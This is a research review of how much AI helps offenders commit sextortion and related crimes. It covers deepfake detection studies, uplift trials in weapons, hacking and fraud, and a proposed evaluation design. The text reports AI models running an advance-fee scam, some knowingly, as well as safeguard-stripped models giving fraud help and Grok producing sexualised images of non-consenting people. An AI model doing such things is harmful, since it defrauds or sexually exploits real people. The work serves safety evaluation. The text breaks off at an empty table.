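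Recent experiments disagree widely about how well people detect such pictures. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used ChatGPT to make pictures of invented people and of celebrities. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a web-based test. The highest accuracy comes from human results that *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses as a comparison for AI models. In the experiments in this table, someone who guessed every time would get about half the answers right:

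| Experiment | Participants | Pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Kramer and colleagues | 110 | Invented people | 43% |
| Kramer and colleagues | 115 | Celebrities | 52% |
| Kramer and colleagues | 127 | Celebrities, next to two real photos of them | 58% |
| Pavão | 165 | Deliberately difficult cases | 54% |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | More than 1,600 | Portraits | 85% |

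The choice of pictures probably explains much of the spread. Pavão picked fakes that were hard to spot, while Kramer and colleagues matched each fake to a real photo and adjusted details such as brightness and blur. The generator matters too, as people in the portrait test recognised 89% of the images from one AI model but 80% of those from another. According to *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), earlier research found that accuracy dropped substantially for pictures from more advanced models, so even the 85% may fall as models improve. Training helps a little. In an experiment described in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after people learned about typical flaws.

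The celebrity experiment is the most relevant to blackmail, because people who receive a fake nude usually know the person it depicts. Participants who were more familiar with a celebrity's face were better at recognising real photos but, if anything, slightly worse at spotting fakes. Kramer and colleagues estimate from their model that people who knew the face very well would spot 29% of the fakes, and those who hardly knew it 34%. Parents know their child far better than anyone knows a film star, and may notice an unfamiliar room or a missing scar. But none of these experiments used sexual images, and classmates generally don't know what the body in a fake nude should look like.

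People outside a laboratory also have less reason to be suspicious. The participants knew that some of the pictures were fake and had been asked to find them. A classmate who receives a nude of someone he knows may never consider whether it is fake.

### How people react to an image they know is fake

A fake image may still give a blackmailer some power after everyone has been told it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that warnings about deepfake videos only partly work. In one of their three experiments, 275 people watched a video of a fictional official and rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among people who saw a deepfake of him admitting to a bribe with no warning, 0.62 among those first warned that this particular video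 was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group for whom background noise covered the confession.

The warning therefore removed about three-fifths of the fake's effect. Across the experiments, the video influenced even people who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the set-up may have contributed to this, because some participants could have treated the video as part of a fictional story they were supposed to interpret.

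PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* describes a study that suggests the same. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The ill feeling had mostly faded by the end of the week, but even a few days of it might be harder on a teenager who has to go to school the next morning than on a politician.

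Research on sexual fakes suggests that bystanders mostly sympathise with the person depicted. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the US, Britain and Australia an AI-made nude of an adult who doesn't exist. They asked participants to imagine that someone had made it from a real person's clothed photo and posted it on social media. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the harm of sharing it at about 4.2 when the picture showed a woman and 4.1 when it showed a man. They also assigned the victims some blame, about 2.5 on a scale where 1 meant none, even though the victims had only posted an ordinary photo.

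No group saw a nude described as real, so the experiment can't show whether knowing that an image is fake reduces the blame. In some places, that knowledge may not help much. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that women were more likely to face blame and social punishment even when others knew the content was fake.

Interviews give a better idea of why someone might give in to a threat they know is based on a lie. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been targets of sexual fakes, including threats to make or share them, and ten people who had committed such abuse. One man sent a woman fake images of herself, insisted they were real and told her nobody else would know the difference. Another woman's manager had followed a fake account in her name, thinking it was her side business.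 Victims said having to prove an image was fake was a burden, and the threat of exposure made them anxious all the time.

These accounts make it plausible that a fake can coerce someone, but 15 interviews can't show how often this happens. Flynn and colleagues looked for people with this experience, so they would not have heard from someone who received a fake, dismissed it and blocked the sender.

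### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how many people comply with threats based on fabricated images, or compared these threats with ones that use real images. Researchers could hardly run such an experiment, because a fair test has to frighten people, and someone who has agreed to a mock threat knows that nothing will happen. If researchers hid the truth, participants might panic, pay or hurt themselves before anyone could explain. Making a fake sexual image of a teenager would itself be a crime in many countries.

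Ethical concerns already limit much milder research. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had participants rate AI-written phishing emails instead of testing the emails on their intended targets. The equivalent for sextortion would be to ask adults what they would do in an imaginary case. But what people predict they will do can differ considerably from what they actually do, as *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* points out about research on bystanders to sexual assault. Many adults would probably say they'd ignore a blackmailer who had only a fake image, but some of them wouldn't ignore one in a real case.

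Comparing real victims is the best alternative. The Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds asked about both manipulated material and compliance. But only about 91 victims reported manipulation and roughly 110 did not, so chance alone could easily produce a gap in compliance of up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. The survey could therefore detect only a large difference, and even that might have other causes. Offenders who use fakes may demand different things or choose different targets, and a victim threatened with a fake by an ex-boyfriend is in a different position from one threatened by a stranger.

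### From consenting adults to frightened teenagers

The findings on trust probably carry over to teenagers best. A lonely 15-year-old might well enjoy an attentive AI companion as much as the adult volunteers did, and an offender could keep up the conversation for much longer than a week. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because the only direct test had 22 participants, all adults who had agreed to talk to strangers.

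The persuasion and phishing results are a weaker guide to sextortion because the experiments measured opinions, small donations and clicks. No participant had to decide within minutes whether to pay a stranger or risk being humiliated in front of people they knew. The results do show that AI can write as effectively as skilled people, which should help an offender who writes badly, whatever the target's age.

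Results from adults probably understate how often teenagers give in after a threat. In Thorn's survey, younger victims were more likely to comply than older ones. The Canadian hotline's reports of teenagers who paid are better evidence than any of these experiments that threats using fabricated images can work.

Adults' reactions to fake nudes may also be a poor guide to how students would react. Participants in Eaton and colleagues' experiment were 51 years old on average, whereas a 15-year-old who is threatened worries about what other 15-year-olds will think.

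## Uplift studies in weapons, cybercrime and fraud

Uplift studies measure how much an AI system helps people by comparing those who have it with similar people who don't. The persuasion experiments mostly compared an AI system with a person. Most uplift studies are about biological weapons or hacking, and a few are about fraud, but no published one appears to be about sextortion.

### How an uplift trial works

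In a standard uplift study, researchers recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets an AI system plus ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the other gets only the ordinary tools. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the scorers don't know who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled.

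An uplift study's result depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running one. Some comparison groups had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts, which would make the same AI system look less useful. Keeping the comparison group away from AI is also getting harder, because companies now build it into everyday software. An offender's ordinary tools in 2026 arguably include last year's chatbots. But if researchers update the comparison group's tools every year, each new model may seem to add little even as the total effect of AI grows large.

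Researchers can't recruit real offenders, so they usually use students or professionals, who don't have an offender's motives or experience. Each study also has to test a particular route to harm. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule it out on others.

The word "uplift" causes confusion. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations use it for any improvement in human performance, others use it only for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model. Improvement between versions is a different measure, because a new model can outperform the old one without helping anyone do more than they could with a search engine.

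### Biology and other weapons

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

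The pilot's more useful lesson is that a trial can't detect much uplift if most people can complete the task without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy, although they had also helped participants who got stuck.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or four people against five. But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably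 helped people get started and make progress, but few in either group finished.

Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them. Both studies used leading models from around mid-2025, so the difference probably has more to do with the tasks than the models, since people can know what to do in a laboratory without being able to do it.

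*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a third kind of outcome, a written plan. Amazon researchers had 527 non-experts plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers set a threshold for material improvement: it had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with AI. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded it in a retest.

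Experts also rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. But three of the four types showed no material uplift, so good instructions from a model are weak evidence that people will produce better plans. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement in the revised plans could have come from a second day's work. Nobody carried out a plan either, so the scores reflect experts' opinions about what would succeed.

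### Hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to attempt three attacks on practice systems. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, and most of the estimated effects of AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills.

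Among participants who completed a challenge, novices also finished 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both are hard to interpret because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, their times would make the AI group look slower.

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found similar signs that AI helps beginners most. In 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight hacking tasks, those with AI-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who worked both with and without AI, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best. Part of this could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. A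 separate task-by-task comparison was not statistically significant.

The RAND trial also shows how quickly such results can go out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which can run programs and carry out a series of actions themselves, on the same challenges. Agents available in April 2026 solved every challenge in under an hour each, with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. When RAND published the human trial in late May, anyone able to install such an agent could already do what most of the trial's participants couldn't. The practice systems had no active defenders, so real attacks are probably harder, but the finding of "limited uplift" was still a poor guide to what a novice could do with the latest tools.

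### The UK AI Security Institute's fraud evaluation

The closest precedent for sextortion is a test of fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, worked with police and policy experts at UK AISI to examine three crimes:

- **Romance scams:** an offender invents an identity on a dating service, builds trust over time and asks for money.
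- **CEO impersonation:** an offender poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer money or reveal sensitive information.
- **Identity theft:** an offender obtains someone's personal data and uses it in their name.

The researchers wrote three versions of each scenario, for a lone offender with few technical skills, one with technical skills, and an organised group. They divided each crime into six stages: planning, researching targets, creating false identities or documents, contacting and deceiving people, avoiding detection, and reaching more targets. For each stage, they asked the model an opening question and a follow-up, so a full conversation contained 12 questions. Testing 14 models in several settings produced 20,088 evaluations.

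No people took part as offenders or victims, so the evaluation measured whether a model's answers looked useful for fraud, not whether they helped anyone commit fraud more successfully.

Mai and colleagues developed two six-point scales with the experts. "Actionability" measured whether the model had produced something an offender could use, and "information access" measured whether it had gathered information better than a web search would. An AI model graded the answers after the researchers had compared its scores with those of human experts. The shares for a score of 3 follow from the others by subtraction:

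| Score | Actionability | Share of answers | Information access | Share of answers |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or the equivalent of a basic search | 67.5% |
| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Information organised better than by manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material or a working tool | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or hard-to-find information | 7.5% |

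Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave fraudsters minimal practical help unless someone worked hard to get around the models' safeguards. That conclusion is fair for ready-to-use material but harder to accept for information, where nearly a third of the answers scored above the level of a basic search.

The low scores also don't distinguish models that know about fraud but refuse to answer from models that can give only generic answers. The difference matters because offenders can download some models and remove their safeguards. The scores seem to reflect safeguards more than ability. In the evaluation, two models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of their answers, about four times the overall rate. Newer and larger models were not consistently more helpful, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the least helpful on both scales.

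UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for a wider audience, says the most helpful answers came almost entirely from downloadable models with weakened or removed safeguards. But if the two altered models had supplied two-fourteenths of all answers, they would account for only about 57% of the high scores for actionability and 20% of those for information. Their real share was probably lower, because the researchers ran many of the other models in several settings. Some of the remaining high scores may come from models with weak safeguards, but removing safeguards was not the only way to get a useful answer.

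The type of offender made little difference to the scores. Models gave the most help with CEO impersonation, then romance scams, then identity theft, although all three averages were low. One possible reason for this order is that a request for a friendly message looks much the same whether the sender is honest or not. If so, a model's safeguards may protect less against the early, friendly part of sextortion than against requests for an explicit threat.

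The comparison with web search is the weakest part of the design. As Mai and colleagues acknowledge, experts judged what a search would find, and nobody actually ran one. Experts can overestimate what a beginner would find, since they know which terms to search for and which results to trust. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, novices with internet access were far less accurate than those with AI. A similar gap in fraud would mean the evaluation understates uplift.

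The evaluation also leaves out much of what matters for sextortion. It covers only text, so it gives no evidence about fabricated images, cloned voices or video. Its questions were fixed in advance, whereas an offender would follow up on whatever answer seemed most useful. The models it tested are old by the standards of late 2026, a serious limitation given what happened to the RAND result.

### From giving advice to running the scam

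In Mai and colleagues' evaluation, the AI system advised an offender who would then do the work. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested whether newer models would do the work themselves. In each conversation, one of ten models played both the buyer and a seller who collects a delivery fee for a free item that will never arrive. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance. One model refused every time, but eight took part in almost every conversation.

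In 133 conversations, the seller identified the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway. Some other models protected the buyer without refusing, by agreeing to payment on delivery. Counting refusals would therefore have been a poor measure of how often the buyer lost money.

The 61% can't be used to estimate how many people would pay, because the buyers were AI models instructed to want the item, and Squire set out to measure models' willingness to run the scam, not their skill at it. Models may also be much less willing to take part in sexual blackmail than in a small marketplace fraud, especially if the target appears to be a child. But the results show why a low score for advice is only partly reassuring. A model could still help an offender who already knows how the crime works by holding the conversations for him.

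### A proposal to make uplift a core measure

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should routinely measure "harmful capability uplift", meaning how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm. Most safety tests check whether a model ever produces dangerous material. The paper argues that this doesn't show whether anyone could use the material, or whether they could have managed without it.

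They recommend testing people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Testing the system alone helps show whether the person contributes anything or just passes on its answer. Their main measure is a ratio:

**uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI**

If AI raises the completion rate from 25% to 30%, the ratio is 1.2. If nobody can complete the task without AI but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that AI has given people a new capability. The ratio is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't show the starting rate, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give a ratio of 5.

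Researchers can't ask participants to commit serious crimes, so the proposal relies on proxy tasks, which are harmless but use the same skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks before anyone draws conclusions about the dangerous task. They suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on those similar tasks. This is better than choosing a proxy because it looks like the dangerous task, but a proxy that barely meets the threshold would leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

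They also propose estimating the uplift of new models from standard test scores, so that developers don't have to run a human trial for every release. This may work for small updates, but it would be risky when the way people use AI changes, as it did between the chatbots in RAND's trial and the agents that later solved its challenges.

The proposal's statistical advice conflicts with some other guidance. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they accept the usual 5% significance level, want a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to cause concern, and warn against strict corrections for testing many outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims. The stricter rule makes sense for a claim that AI has caused harm, but the more lenient one is probably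 better for a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missed danger.

Vaccaro and colleagues give an uplift ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. As a threshold for concern, that would be far too high for a common crime. If AI increased financial sextortion by only 20% (a ratio of 1.2), a hotline that would otherwise receive 50,000 reports a year would receive another 10,000.

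Detecting smaller effects requires much larger trials. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 76 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 25%. Hong and colleagues' groups were almost exactly that size. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with the same probability would take about 715 people per group. A trial large enough to rule out a dramatic effect on a rare catastrophe can therefore be too small to detect a doubling.

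### Skill and scale

Much of the trial design carries over to sextortion. Researchers can assign access to AI at random, give everyone realistic ordinary tools and keep scorers from knowing who had AI. They should also test beginners and experienced people separately, because there are signs that AI helps beginners more. And they should record each step, since Hong and colleagues found more evidence of uplift in partial progress than in completion.

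The main question in weapons trials is whether AI can help a novice complete a rare and difficult task. That question applies less well to financial sextortion, which needs little skill. If a trial had people write a persuasive message, many might do well enough without AI, and the trial would have the same problem as the Los Alamos pilot.

Evidence from criminal forums also suggests that AI's main benefit to offenders is not skill. Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had lowered the skill barrier to cybercrime. Low-skilled offenders found ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools, and newcomers valued the company of other offenders as much as the knowledge. AI mainly affected work that offenders had already largely automated, including social media bots and some romance scams. Sundriyal and colleagues found that in the part of the darknet forum with the most discussion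 of AI, posts about AI drew no more attention than other posts, which suggests that it had become a routine tool there.

For sextortion, the gain may therefore lie in volume. In an invented example, a blackmailer handles 20 conversations a day and 3% of the targets pay. With AI he handles 60, but the conversations are slightly less convincing and only 2.5% pay:

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI | Uplift ratio |
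|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations a day | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Share of targets who pay | 3% | 2.5% | 0.83 |
| Paying victims a day | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In a trial that measured only success per conversation, AI would appear to have made the blackmailer worse at his crime, even though he now has two and a half times as many paying victims. A test of his knowledge of blackmail might show no change.

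The insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* still found trafficked workers cheaper than AI, but that may not last. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, including the simulated buyer. At that price, a $50 payment would cover more than 3,000 conversations. Those chats usually ended in payment by the third turn, so weeks of grooming would cost more, and the figure leaves out an offender's other costs. Even so, the cost of conversation seems unlikely to limit financial sextortion for long.

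In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that evaluations of hacking risk should consider whether attackers would adopt a tool and what they would gain economically, as well as what the model can do. In their case study, the models agreed to most requests but were only moderately accurate, and the researchers judged the risk to be moderate. A moderately capable model could matter more in sextortion, because offenders lose little when a conversation fails.

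A trial can just as easily miss other gains. If every participant writes in their native language, it can't detect the benefit to an offender who doesn't speak his target's language. When measuring speed, the minutes of attention an offender gives each target matter more than the time between first contact and threat, which is often only hours already. Gains in anonymity are even harder to test, because an afternoon laboratory trial can't show whether police would have identified the offender months later.

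Fabricated images are the main exception to the point about skill. A nudification tool may give someone who can't edit pictures the kind of new capability that weapons trials are designed to measure, and a text-only evaluation like UK AISI's can't detect it.

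## How to design an uplift evaluation for sextortion

Many parts of the design below come from trials of other harms, and those parts have citations. The rest, including most of the proxy tasks and all the invented examples, is inferred from how sextortion works, and nobody has tried it yet.

### Choosing the offender and the step

Evaluators first have to decide whose abilities they want to measure. Mai and colleagues' three types of fraudster are a good starting point, but in sextortion technical skill probably matters less than whether the offender knows the victim. A peer or former partner should therefore replace the technically skilled loner:

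| Offender | Where AI is most likely to help | Who could stand in for them |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Talking to strangers, inventing an identity, making a fake image | Adults with no experience of sales or image editing |
| Peer or former partner | Making a fake image | Nobody, because tests of the image system are enough |
| Organised group | Handling more conversations, working in other languages | Experienced customer-service or sales staff |

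Paying these stand-ins for each success would make their motivation slightly more like that of an offender who lives off the proceeds. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that incentives can change performance dramatically and that bonuses give people in the comparison group a reason to cheat.

Participants also need practice. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. An organised group would train its staff, so a trial that gives people a new tool for one afternoon would understate what such a group could do. If every participant gets several sessions, evaluators can see whether the benefit is still growing when the trial ends.

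Which step to test depends on where AI could plausibly change the crime. Wyss and colleagues argue that AI removes the need to obtain a real image but does not change the payment stage, which is a reason to test images and conversation first. A trial with people cannot ethically include the threat itself, so the evaluation will always have a gap there.

### Choosing the baseline

An offender who can't use one company's chatbot can download another model for free. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each new downloadable model with existing tools and with companies' closed models, and says most evaluations still don't do this systematically. A trial of a closed model should likewise give the comparison group access to downloadable models. If that group has only a search engine, the trial will attribute to the tested model help that was already available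 elsewhere.

A sextortion trial therefore needs four conditions:

1. People with ordinary tools but no generative AI, such as web search, translation software and a proven template for the task.
2. People with the same tools plus the best freely downloadable models.
3. People with all of this plus the system under test.
4. The system under test working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the first, third and fourth conditions. The second condition and the template are additions. The template stands in for the ready-made scripts that offenders share.

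In an invented example, 20% of people agree to a request in the no-AI condition, 28% in the open-model condition and 30% in the tested-system condition. The tested system adds two percentage points to what open models offer, while AI as a whole adds ten. The developer could fairly call its system's contribution small, but hotline staff would care about the ten-point increase, so evaluators should publish both figures.

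Evaluators could fix the first condition at the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, and update only the second every year. Updating both could hide AI's total effect, which one expert called a "boiling frog" problem.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that participants in the first condition could still use a chatbot at home after the day's session. The experts suggested lending people restricted laptops, blocking sites and offering an amnesty at the end, so that participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay. Evaluators also need a version of the tested system that doesn't change. One expert saw a model start refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment.

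The fourth condition shows whether the offender needs to be there at all. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a second ratio for this purpose:

**synergy ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone**

Suppose that 20% of partners agree when people work alone, 30% when people use AI and 35% when AI works by itself. The uplift ratio is 1.5 (30/20), but the synergy ratio is 0.86 (30/35), so AI succeeds more often without the person. An offender would then do better to leave the system unattended, and his own time would no longer limit how many people he could approach.

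### Harmless tasks for each step

| Step | Harmless proxy task | Main measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning trust | Chat with a consenting adult for several days, then make an innocuous request | Share of partners who agree | Risky requests, teenagers, and strangers who never answer |
| Writing in a second language | Chat with native speakers of a language the participant doesn't know | Share of partners who take the writer for a native speaker | Teenage slang, and whether fluency leads to more victims |
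| Handling many targets | Hold as many useful conversations as possible | Conversations per operator-hour that meet a quality standard | Finding targets and keeping accounts open |
| Getting a system to make a fake | Ask it to alter clothing in a photo, with image generation switched off | Refusal rate | Services built never to refuse |
| Making the fake convincing | Make harmless edits to photos of consenting adults | How often people who know them think the edit is real | Sexual content and the shock of seeing it |

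The week-long texting experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* is a workable model for the trust task. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, limited the chats to text, set up keyword alerts, reviewed the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping. They told everyone the truth immediately afterwards and let them delete their data. They recorded no adverse events, although one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Researchers running a larger trial should expect the deception to hurt some participants and should check on them a few weeks later.

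Two changes would make the task more informative. A new trial could drop the requirement to chat for at least 15 minutes a day and count how many partners keep replying. It could also replace the single request with several small ones, assigned in the same way in every condition. Researchers might ask partners to fill in a short survey, move to a second messaging service that the researchers run, and then send a photo of a household object. The series would show whether AI's advantage shrinks as requests become more personal, though agreeing to all three would not show that someone would send a nude picture.

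Evaluators should give more weight to what partners do than to how good the messages look. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length without improving the ability researchers care about. Graders might prefer polished paragraphs to the clumsy two-word replies a real teenager would send.

For the language task, the first condition must include translation software, because it can already do part of what a chatbot does. Partners could play a guessing game or plan an imaginary trip with the writer, then say where they think the writer grew up. If AI helps people sound native but doesn't help them keep the conversation going, the two measures will show different effects.

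Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* described early trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. An evaluation could test this harmlessly by having operators help visitors plan an invented holiday, counting only conversations in which the operator learned three of the visitor's preferences. Otherwise, an operator could score well by sending forty people a greeting. AI systems could play the visitors in a pilot, but they wouldn't get bored and leave as real people do.

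### Testing image systems without making sexual images

Reuters reporters tested Grok in January 2026 with fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They asked for images without nudity that showed sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts in the middle of the month and 29 of 43 at the end. Three rival chatbots refused every time.

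This simple test found a very large difference between companies. It is less useful for showing change, because chance alone could explain Grok's drop from 82% to 67%. The test also shows why "did not comply" and "refused" need separate categories. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it failed to reply, gave a generic error or produced pictures of someone else, and a user who gets an error may try again.

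But the reporters' test created sexualised pictures of real people. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) argue in *BODYBENCH* that such tests can harm the person shown even if that person agreed, and they used only pictures of computer-generated adults in everyday clothes. A safer test would use the same kind of pictures and stop before the system generated an image. The developer would record whether the system was about to accept or refuse, then cancel the request. An outside evaluator would need the developer's help to do this. No test of this kind should use a picture of a child.

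Systems might treat invented people differently from real ones, which would make the results misleading. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested four image-editing systems and found little difference in how they handled AI-generated and human-made images. Evaluators could still check this with a small set of photos from consenting adults, if the same cancellation applied.

A system's refusal rate for unsafe requests means little without its refusal rate for harmless ones. In one test, a model running on the researchers' own computer accepted every harmless edit but blocked no unsafe ones. A system that refused every picture containing a person would block unsafe edits of people, but it would also refuse harmless ones. Evaluators should therefore include ordinary requests, such as changing the colour of a coat, and report both rates.

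Some systems never refuse, so evaluations of them should measure how convincing their fakes are. Qiwei and colleagues judge an image by whether it is sexualised, whether it looks natural and whether the person is recognisable. Evaluators can test the last two qualities on harmless edits. For example, they could show a volunteer's friends some real photos of the volunteer and some edited to show different clothes, and ask which are real. Unlike strangers, friends could draw on what they know of the volunteer's face and wardrobe.

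### How many people a trial of trust would need

Suppose that 20% of partners agree to the innocuous request without AI, and evaluators want to detect a rise to 30%. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people per group. Stricter standards and smaller effects increase the number:

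| Rise to detect | Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% to 30% | 5% | 80% | 290 |
| 20% to 30% | 5% | 95% | 480 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.5% | 80% | 490 |
| 28% to 30% | 5% | 80% | 8,100 |

The last row is the two-point difference between open models and the tested system in the example above. Hardly anyone could afford that trial. Developers can usually show that AI as a whole makes a difference, or that their own system doesn't add much to open models, but not that it adds nothing.

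Even 290 is probably too low. In the texting experiment, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study withdrew. At that rate, evaluators would have to recruit about 45% more people than they need. Partners who talk to the same operator also tend to respond alike, because some operators are more charming than others. If each operator has ten partners and 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between operators, the requirement rises by another 45%. The two adjustments together raise 290 to about 610. For comparison, the median trial discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants in total, and Gupta and colleagues list weapons studies with as few as eight.

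A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a system is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. With 290 people per group and a compliance rate of exactly 20% in both, evaluators could rule out a rise of more than about 5.5 percentage points, but not a rise of three points, which would mean many more people complying across many thousands of targets.

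Romero-Severson and colleagues put less emphasis on statistical power. They say there is no objective way to determine the best size for an uplift study, and want researchers to learn how uplift works and how different people interact with AI. That is a good reason to keep every transcript and run a small pilot first. Researchers might learn from twenty conversations that AI helps mainly by answering at three in the morning, an effect they hadn't planned to measure, but a pilot can't support a claim that a system is safe to release.

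### Why volume is easier to measure

Suppose an operator handles 10 conversations an hour without AI and 40 with it, and 5% of partners agree to the request either way. AI hasn't made him more persuasive, but two partners now agree per hour instead of one every two hours. With AI, the share who agree could fall to 1.25% and he would still get as many agreements per hour as he did without it.

Detecting an effect this large takes far fewer participants. If operators' natural speeds vary by around 40%, a handful of people per group would be enough to detect a fourfold rise in speed, and about 50 per group would be enough to detect a 25% rise. Checking that the success rate stayed the same would take many more conversations. Still, evaluators with little money should probably start with volume, which is also where AI seems most likely to help organised offenders.

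The fourfold gain is an upper limit on the increase in the number of victims. A trial supplies willing partners on request, so it measures how fast an offender could work if he never ran out of targets.

### From separate results to an estimate of harm

In the formula for people harmed, each step multiplies the one before. Evaluators can therefore multiply the ratios from separate trials, as in this invented example:

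| Ratio of results with AI to results without it | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
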